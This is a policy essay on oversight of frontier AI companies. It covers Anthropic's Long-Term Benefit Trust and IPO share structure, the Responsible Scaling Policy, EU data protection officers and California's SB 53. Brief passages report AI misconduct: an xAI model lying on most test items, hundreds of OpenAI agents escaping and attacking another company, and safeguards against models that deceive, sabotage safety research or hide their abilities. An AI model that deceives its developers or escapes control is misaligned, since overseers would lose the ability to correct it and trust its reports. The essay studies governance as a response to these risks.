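Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's as a warning about OpenAI and Anthropic. They call its independent directors "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors but can't be replaced by them. The usual worry is that such guardians will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. Their term "Ben & Jerry's risk" means the danger that guardians will both harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the settlements, but Zinger ended up with permanent rights to sell there.

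Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI directors' failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, which endangered investors' money. Several researchers with a reputation for caution later left and started competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring leaves the risk in place, because its directors must still ignore investors' interests on safety questions. They don't expect another crisis soon, since the directors are new and know that if they abandoned a project, employees could take it elsewhere.

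The evidence that guardians harm investors is weaker than the paper suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results as its costs rose. Its chief executive announced his retirement more than a year later, after an activist investor had joined the board. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

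Fried and Reiter argue that the directors went beyond the company's historical mission, on matters such as sustainability and farming, and ignored a requirement to be nonpartisan. But the mission statement they quote also includes a promise to "eliminate injustices" in "international communities". The directors could reasonably cite those words, much as both sides at OpenAI could cite the benefit of humanity.

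The outcome also supports the view that Ben & Jerry's directors had too little authority. They failed largely because Unilever could transfer the Israeli business without their consent. If they had been able to block the transfer, Zinger's licence would have expired as they intended, although Unilever might have suffered more. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. With only two failures to study, it is hard to tell whether the guardians had too much authority or too little.

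Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of shareholders can remove the guardians. They expect the threat of removal to stop the guardians from going too far, but acknowledge that it also makes the guardians more likely to do too little.

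## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2021 Anthropic's founders wrote an independent committee into the company's first investment documents, because they wanted most of the company's directors to answer to people with no financial stake in it. The committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees now have the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he had assumed nobody would ever copy the similar board at Ben & Jerry's, which he called "an ill-considered arrangement". The trustees may support safety staff who fail to persuade their managers, but they can't give the managers orders.

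### The 2023 design

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because the public had no way to hold the directors to their mission. Anthropic thought AI might have effects of unprecedented scale on people who never deal with the company and so cannot bargain with it, as customers and suppliers can.

Anthropic therefore amended its certificate of incorporation to add a special class of stock, Class T, whose holder could elect and remove some of the directors. It gave all of this stock to the trust. Under the terms described by the company's outside lawyers (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*), the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four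 years in any case.

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law with the same purpose as the company. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its public benefit, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees themselves, much as Ben & Jerry's independent directors did, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms and hold no stake in the company.

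The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the company's shares. Under a separate agreement, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

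Few people can force the trustees to use these powers. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement allows enforcement by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. The trustees are meant to restrain most of these same parties in their pursuit of profit.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes in it. The trustees could change it by agreement with the shareholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic described as a failsafe. The required supermajority would rise as the trustees gained power, but Anthropic did not give the percentages in its announcement.

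### From a warning to a vote

Suppose Joan works at Anthropic and again finds a new model too helpful to hackers. The launch is three weeks away and her manager won't delay it. Even if the trustees learn of her findings and agree with her, they cannot stop the launch themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in its stock market filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company's leaders and try to persuade the directors.

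If the board votes on the launch and all four of the trust's directors oppose it, they block it four to three. If one of them sides with the other three directors, the launch goes ahead. The trustees could then remove that director and elect someone who took the risk more seriously, but three weeks is not long to find a suitable person, and a new director couldn't undo the launch. The threat of removal is more useful for influencing how directors approach the next launch.

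This power is weaker than the one OpenAI's nonprofit gave its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release directly. But Anthropic's trustees are more independent than most of OpenAI's nonprofit directors. Nine of the 11 directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board also help run the company, while Anthropic's trustees sit only on their own board.

The trustees also need to hear about the problem. They have a broad right to information, and neither of the lawyers' two examples of a reason to refuse would normally cover safety test results, but they have to know what to ask for. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected them to concentrate on matters such as whether its leaders had good incentives to test future models for catastrophic risks, and that it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions. Joan's manager may regard a launch she considers dangerous as an ordinary commercial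 decision and see no reason to mention it to the trustees.

### The founders' share and the stock market listing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public. It set and announced a price of $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and the sale closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026). According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale.

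A listing can endanger a company's mission because new shareholders may want higher profits and can usually replace the directors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, wrote that the listing would put more pressure on Anthropic's unusual structure. The company responded by giving its new investors very little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file before the sale, sets out five classes of stock:

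| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9 percent of the vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
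| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trustees don't choose, so the founders' single Class F share decides all three seats. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, new stock can't dilute this share, and a founder keeps a say in it even after giving away 98 percent of his or her own shares. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share follows the Class A holders' vote. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, while the trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

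Investors with the most to gain from faster growth therefore have little formal control. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, before slight dilution from some extra shares. Zinner reports that both hold non-voting stock. Several of Anthropic's suppliers also bought non-voting shares. Suppliers may still have influence through their contracts, which determine, for example, when Anthropic can draw on financing, but Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used such terms to pressure the company.

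The founders themselves have a lot of money at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, though all seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes. Even a founder who cares deeply about safety may find it hard to judge a costly delay impartially, and the trustees are supposed to provide that impartiality.

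The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission. Delaware law now requires those suing to own $2 million of stock, which was about 24,100 shares at the offering price.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Before the listing, outsiders had difficulty finding out how shareholders could remove the trust's powers. loops searched the certificate of incorporation in force in early October and found no clause that let other shareholders override the trustees. Anthropic could convert the trust's stock into ordinary stock, but only with the trustees' consent. The failsafe Anthropic had described in 2023 was therefore probably in the trust agreement, which was still private. A voting agreement was also still private, and loops warned that it might restrict whom the trustees could elect.

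Mowshowitz studied the October filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Descriptions of the employees' Class E stock fit this reading. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to use the stock for tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes it as a vote on "specified protections". The employees' votes seem to matter most for changes to the company's structure, and they give employees no say over whether to release a particular model.

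The Class E vote still gives Joan a power that safety staff at Google and OpenAI lack. If the founders needed the employees' support to weaken the trust, she and her colleagues could refuse it without threatening to resign, however easily Anthropic could replace them.

But employees could also use their votes against the trustees. If the trustees elected directors who halted a very profitable model, Anthropic's employees, many of whom own stock, might prefer the founders' judgement, much as OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against its directors in 2023. They might be able to help the founders overrule the trustees with an ordinary vote, without having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's staff did.

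The trustees are much safer from outside investors. As long as the founders' share exists, the public can't outvote it on general matters. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because nobody else will then have comparable power. Until then, the trustees' independence depends heavily on seven current or former employees and their colleagues.

### Appointments and vacancies

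The trustees' main power is choosing directors. Before the listing, loops counted three people in the trust's four seats: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic had not announced who chose Liddell, so loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. The other three directors were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; its president, Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

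The fourth seat had belonged to Jay Kreps, who resigned in May 2026. The trustees had still not replaced him by 7 October, so although they had the right to elect a majority of the board, they had elected only three of its six sitting directors. Anthropic's certificate gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei could have decided in favour of release.

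Narasimhan had joined only in mid-April. If loops is right about Liddell, the trust's directors held an actual majority for about six weeks at most before Kreps left. Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four seats now requires someone else's approval as well as the trustees'. If that approval must come from the founders or the rest of the board, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

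The trust has changed even more than the board. The first trustees were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health and development charities; Zach Robinson, the interim head of a charity associated with effective altruism; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Only Shah is still a trustee, and Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

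Anthropic later announced that the trustees had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. He joined in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg. *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构*, by 杨, lists his colleagues at that point as Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. By late October, Cuéllar was no longer listed as a trustee and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined. One of the five seats was still vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus in November.

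The four trustees have experience in government, medicine and science. Stubbs also advised part of Harvard on generative AI and helped it get access to models including Anthropic's (The Harvard Crimson, *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down*, 2026). But unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

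That could make it harder for Joan to get a hearing. A former central banker may be very good at noticing when executives are ignoring a risk or telling the board only what it wants to hear. But if Joan and her manager disagree about what a test of a model's hacking skills implies, most of the trustees would probably need someone else to explain who is right, and the obvious experts work for the company. The trustees can use their right to the company's resources to question staff directly, and they could seek outside advice.

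### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In an argument with her manager, Joan would probably cite the Responsible Scaling Policy before mentioning the trust. Anthropic first published this safety framework in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels according to how dangerous their abilities were, and each level required certain safeguards against theft and misuse. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the original policy, under which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if they are about to reach a level whose safeguards aren't ready.

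Some employees took this promise seriously. A critic of Anthropic quoted in the same essay says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. The comparison is only partly accurate, because Anthropic's board could rewrite the policy whenever it chose, whereas Ulysses had told his crew to ignore him if he begged for release.

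The October 2024 version let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation for reporting, and to create a route to the board for complaints about the officer. It also said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Joan would have had few such protections if she had relied only on a published charter. But the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the co-founders who now share control of the company, so she would have been reporting her manager's decision to someone with a large stake in the launch.

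Under the same version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for it to go ahead. Before acting, they had to share their decision with the board and the trustees, along with the report on the model's abilities and any internal or outside feedback. If that feedback included Joan's objection, the trustees would see it even if they had never heard of her. They could not veto the decision, but they would have time to question it.

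The board could also amend the policy without the trustees' consent, though it had to consult them first. An employee who cited the policy therefore had to rely on a promise that Anthropic could change.

### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. A manager at OpenAI could use much the same argument against the charter's promise to assist a rival. The argument may be right, since a pause by one company wouldn't stop its competitors from building the same dangerous model. But Anthropic also faced competitors in 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion and had far less to lose by stopping.

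The change made it harder for Joan to win an argument with her manager. Under the old policy, she only had to show that a model had reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. He could dispute her measurements, but if they were right, he had to do what the policy required. Now he can accept her measurements and reply that a pause would only help less careful rivals. To answer him, Joan would have to predict what several other companies will do, and she is no better placed to do that than he is.

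The October filing suggests that Anthropic still holds this view. According to Mowshowitz, the company is willing to have outside evaluators work within it, but will slow down developing more powerful models only if the rest of the industry does too. The trustees could try to persuade the company to go further. According to *The Filing*, published by thesythesis.ai, they can also request an outside review of the risk reports in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. Such a review could show that a report had understated a danger, but someone else would still have to decide what to do about it.

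The trustees' responsibility for the February change is hard to judge. They gained the right to elect four directors that month but had not yet filled all four seats. Even if they had objected, they could not have blocked the change through a board majority.

Critics could also accuse Anthropic of warning about dangerous AI while racing to build it. Lichtenberg notes that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its October filing. Yet Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic can answer that a careful company has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's behavior. In 2023 it called this a "race to the top" and said its safety research depended on frontier models and the revenue to pay for them. This may justify building powerful models, but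 it also gives managers a reason to reject almost any costly delay. Safety staff would have a stronger mandate if the company said what evidence would make it stop.

### Influence that outsiders can't see

Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the trustees overrule its managers. Their supporters can reasonably reply that this is how the arrangement should work. If the trustees choose good directors, they should seldom need to remove one. A chief executive who knows the trustees choose most of the board also has a reason to consult them early and avoid plans they would oppose, just as a federal agency may redesign a dam to avoid a lawsuit.

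In 2026, the trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit its release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. If so, they gave advice on the sort of decision the trust was meant to influence, and the company followed it. But Anthropic's managers had their own reasons for caution, including the risk of being blamed for an attack. This episode would be much better evidence of the trustees' power if managers had wanted a wider release but followed the trustees' advice anyway.

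Anthropic has also accepted large costs for its principles, most visibly when it refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026. The refusal shows that the company doesn't always put revenue first, but it is weak evidence about the trust because Anthropic's leaders publicly supported the decision. The trust would matter most if the founders wanted to do something dangerous that the trustees opposed.

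The trustees' handling of the board gives critics better evidence. The trustees could have filled Kreps's seat without confronting management, and doing so would have restored the majority that Anthropic had promised since 2023. They may have had a good excuse, since a suitable director is hard to find just before a stock market listing. If Kreps held the seat that now needs additional approval, the delay may not have been their fault. But they left the chief executive with the deciding vote for months while the company prepared for the listing.

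The trustees could answer some of these doubts without revealing trade secrets. They could publish how often they have asked Anthropic for information, whether it has refused, and whether it has followed their advice on major releases. loops argues that Anthropic should also publish the trust and voting agreements, because the public has an interest in who controls increasingly capable AI. Safety staff have a more practical reason to want this information. Joan would be taking a risk if she went over her manager's head to the trustees, and she has little way of knowing whether they have ever changed a decision that he and his superiors wanted.

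## Data protection officers and California's frontier AI law

OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust get their powers mainly from documents that the companies wrote or negotiated. But legislatures have sometimes given people inside private companies a mandate directly. Since 2018, European law has required many companies to appoint a data protection officer, whom they may not dismiss for doing the job. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Because these employers are private, any strength the mandates have can't come from the job security or habits of the civil service.

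### An adviser whom the company must appoint

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, sets out the data protection officer's job in Articles 37 to 39. Under Article 37, a company must appoint an officer if its core activities involve regularly monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data such as health records. Nearly all public bodies must appoint one too. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor but must know data protection law well.

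Article 38 requires the company to involve the officer early in any question about personal data and to give her the resources she needs. The company may not tell her how to carry out her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management. Article 39 lists her tasks, which include advising the company, monitoring whether it obeys the law and acting as a contact for the regulator.

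Suppose Joan is the data protection officer of a German supermarket chain that wants to follow shoppers around its stores by tracking their phones. If the plan is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the chain must write an impact assessment and ask for Joan's advice on it. If she tells the directors that the tracking is probably unlawful and that they could count customers at the door instead, they can still reject her advice.

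But they would be taking a risk. Guidelines from Europe's regulators recommend that a company record its reasons when it overrules its officer, and a regulator may ask for those reasons if a shopper complains. If the assessment shows a high risk that the chain can't reduce, the chain must consult the regulator before the tracking starts. The regulator can forbid the tracking and fine the chain up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. Shoppers can also sue. Joan therefore has support from the regulator and shoppers, much as an analyst at a dam-building agency has support from the fishing association.

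The GDPR gives Joan both a document that the company is legally required to produce, like NEPA's impact statement, and a post that it must fill, like that of the civil rights officer at Homeland Security.

### Dismissals and conflicts of interest

An employer that wants to dismiss its data protection officer can usually give another reason, such as a reorganisation. Leistritz, a German engineering company, made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer in February 2018 and dismissed that person in July, saying it was outsourcing the work. German law allowed it to dismiss an officer only for just cause, and a reorganisation didn't qualify. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a country could protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does.

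In June 2022, the Court of Justice held in *Leistritz* that a country could give data protection officers stronger protection from dismissal than EU law does, even if the dismissal had nothing to do with the officer's tasks. Companies still had to be able to remove an officer who was no longer qualified or wasn't doing the job properly. The stronger protection in that case came from German law. In a country without such a rule, an officer who lost her job in a reorganisation would have to show that the company was punishing her for her advice.

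*X-FAB Dresden* concerned a data protection officer who also chaired the works council, the body that represents a company's employees. X-FAB removed him as officer in December 2017 because a state regulator thought the two roles conflicted. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2023 that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role requires him to decide why or how the company processes personal data, and it left national courts to apply this test. That June, the Federal Labour Court decided that X-FAB had been entitled to remove him, because a works council chair helps to decide how the council uses employees' data.

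Regulators have fined companies whose data protection officers had conflicts of interest. In 2020 Belgium's regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also ran its compliance, risk management and audit departments. In 2022 Berlin's regulator announced a fine of €525,000 against an online retailer's subsidiary, which it had warned a year earlier. The subsidiary's officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data for it, so he was supposed to check decisions he had made himself.

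The fines are small for companies of this size, but the rule would be useful for AI safety staff. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a co-founder, received employees' reports of possible breaches and also helped decide whether models could go ahead. SB 53 contains no rule like the one in *X-FAB Dresden*, under which he would probably have had to give up one of those roles.

### What the officers told regulators

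In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities investigated whether data protection officers had the position the law requires. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the authorities, reported in January 2024 that they had analysed more than 17,000 replies from organisations and officers. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and that nobody instructed them how to do their work. Organisations consulted them in most cases.

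The authorities also found officers with too little money, time or staff, and others who had conflicts of interest or no regular way to report to top management. Some organisations had failed to appoint a legally required officer. A company can weaken its officer by giving her other jobs and no support staff, even if it never tells her what to write.

The survey's positive results deserve some caution because respondents were describing their own compliance to the authorities that could fine them. The survey also doesn't show how often an officer changed a decision that managers cared about. Still, thousands of private companies employ an adviser whom they are not allowed to instruct, a protection that AI safety staff lack.

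### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates AI developers' safety frameworks and does not create a post like the data protection officer. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

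California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a biological or similar weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

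A framework must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it uses internally. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The legislature did not set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

The other main duties have deadlines, which makes them easier to check:

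| Duty | Deadline | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a new model's risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | On or before release | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | Office of Emergency Services |
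| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with a justification | 30 days | The public |

California's law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death, bodily injury or harm large enough to qualify as catastrophic. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents could therefore escape and attack another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, without necessarily triggering the duty to report.

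Companies also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California Legislature lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The final law has no such requirement, so a company mostly judges its own compliance unless the attorney general investigates.

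### How a voluntary sentence becomes a duty

Gallagher describes a good test case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the work of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework with an unusually definite commitment not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. The commitment was voluntary because SB 53 was not yet law.

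If xAI did the same today, the sentence would become enforceable in four steps:

1. xAI includes the sentence in the framework that it publishes under SB 53.
2. The statute requires xAI to comply with that framework, so keeping the promise is now a legal duty.
3. xAI tests a model, finds that it lies 71.9 percent of the time and releases it anyway.
4. The attorney general sues for a penalty of up to $1 million. He has to prove that xAI broke its own rule, but not that the model hurt anyone or that 50 percent was a sensible limit.

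If xAI also told the public that it was following its framework, he could add a claim for a misleading statement. A safety researcher at the company would also have a much easier argument with her manager, because she could show him the sentence and the score without first having to convince him that a dishonest coding model is dangerous.

But xAI could avoid all this if, before the release, it added "except models designed for coding" to the sentence. It wouldn't need anyone's consent. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. The company might release the model before it publishes the change, and the statute doesn't make clear which version would bind it in the meantime.

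OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to comply with SB 53, explains how the company makes such changes. Executives, several safety and legal officials, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews models, can propose them. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process and present material changes to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". The framework doesn't expressly require the committee's approval.

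### Two documents, one of them binding

Penalties for breaking promises give a company a reason to make vaguer ones. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed policy stayed outside the law, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause.

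OpenAI likewise has a voluntary Preparedness Framework alongside its binding Frontier Governance Framework. Much of the binding document leaves the company room for judgement. OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and says that its tiers for loss of control mostly "remain exploratory". The document makes a firmer commitment that OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the model's remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so an employee who cites this commitment must still persuade the company that the risk is too high.

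Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher cites, offers a reasonable defence of this flexibility. He argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. A threshold written into a statute in 2025 could be useless by now. Separate documents also let a company set itself ambitious goals without paying a penalty each time it misses one. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but points out that an independent expert body under a federal regulator, not the companies themselves, writes the accounting standards that auditors check public companies against. Without something similar for AI, an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework requires so little.

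The penalty is also too small to change many decisions by itself. Suppose an AI company would lose $500 million by delaying a model for two months to add a safeguard that its framework requires. If the state has a 40 percent chance of suing and a 50 percent chance of winning, the expected penalty for one violation is at most 0.4 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $200,000. Under the earlier limit of $10 million, it would have been at most $2 million, still far less than the cost of the delay.

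A dam builder who loses a lawsuit under NEPA may have to stop work, and the delay makes the lawsuit expensive. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. A manager who ignores Joan has more to fear from publicity or a lawsuit under another law than from those penalties.

### Protection for the person who objects

SB 53's provisions on safety staff are stronger. The law protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of the AI safety staff discussed so far would probably qualify.

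Suppose Joan works at OpenAI and reasonably believes that its testing creates a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, or that it has violated SB 53. She can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. OpenAI may not retaliate against her or use a contract to stop her from reporting. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California gave employees no such protection.

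A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If Joan uses it, the company must update her every month on its investigation and on what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom an employee has accused. This could help if a manager leaves her findings out of his report to the board. If her warning reaches the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, the agreement with California also requires the company to give it to Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee. But if the launch is in three weeks, the directors may not see her warning in time. It is also unclear which directors would see it, because OpenAI's framework assigns responsibility for complying with SB 53 to a subsidiary.

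Joan can sue OpenAI if it punishes her for reporting a violation, but not to make it follow its framework. She first has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. OpenAI must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This standard is demanding, so OpenAI would find it harder to use a reorganisation as an excuse than an employer might in a European country that gives data protection officers no extra protection. A judge can stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues into silence. If she wins, the judge can order OpenAI to pay her legal fees.

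A safety employee can safely tell only a few people, though. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI fired three safety employees in autumn 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. One confirmed that they had been the company's contact with two outside organisations, Redwood Research and METR, for reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. SB 53 doesn't include private evaluators in its list of recipients, even if they can understand a technical warning better than the attorney general's lawyers can.

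### The Midas Project's allegations

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

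In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability in indirect tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

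The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore couldn't rule the ability out, and should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, and SB 53 excuses a misleading public statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. But that exception doesn't cover a company's failure to follow its framework, so a judge might still have found a violation if the attorney general had sued.

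In September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the Midas Project broadened its allegations, accusing OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. The Frontier Governance Framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It has three risk tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, which has none. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any category to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or Astra in September.

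OpenAI had instead assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity. The company again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the framework "the foundation of our approach" and said the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the framework includes no assessment for loss of control, a danger that had become visible that summer.

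OpenAI's statements weaken the complaint about missing tiers. The company promised to use the tiers only where appropriate and practicable, and did not plainly promise to publish them. It also said its approach to harmful manipulation was still at an early stage.

The complaint about loss of control is more serious. OpenAI says in the same framework that it currently estimates how likely and severe loss-of-control risks are. If it made no such estimate for Astra, it may have broken its framework. If it did, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of any resulting assessment of catastrophic risk by the time it released the model. OpenAI might answer that other tests covered the same danger under a different name, but it would then have to show which ones.

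Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies. They can choose their own plan and change it when they need to, as long as they follow it and don't lie about it. OpenAI seems to think the law should require more. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company wanted California's rules to go beyond reporting.

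### No SB 53 case yet

California does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53. When Nolan asked about the February allegation, the attorney general's office said it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The California Department of Justice brought its November suit against OpenAI under older laws, so the Midas Project's allegations remain untested. The lack of a case doesn't show that companies are complying, since the statute is less than a year old and investigations are often slow and confidential.

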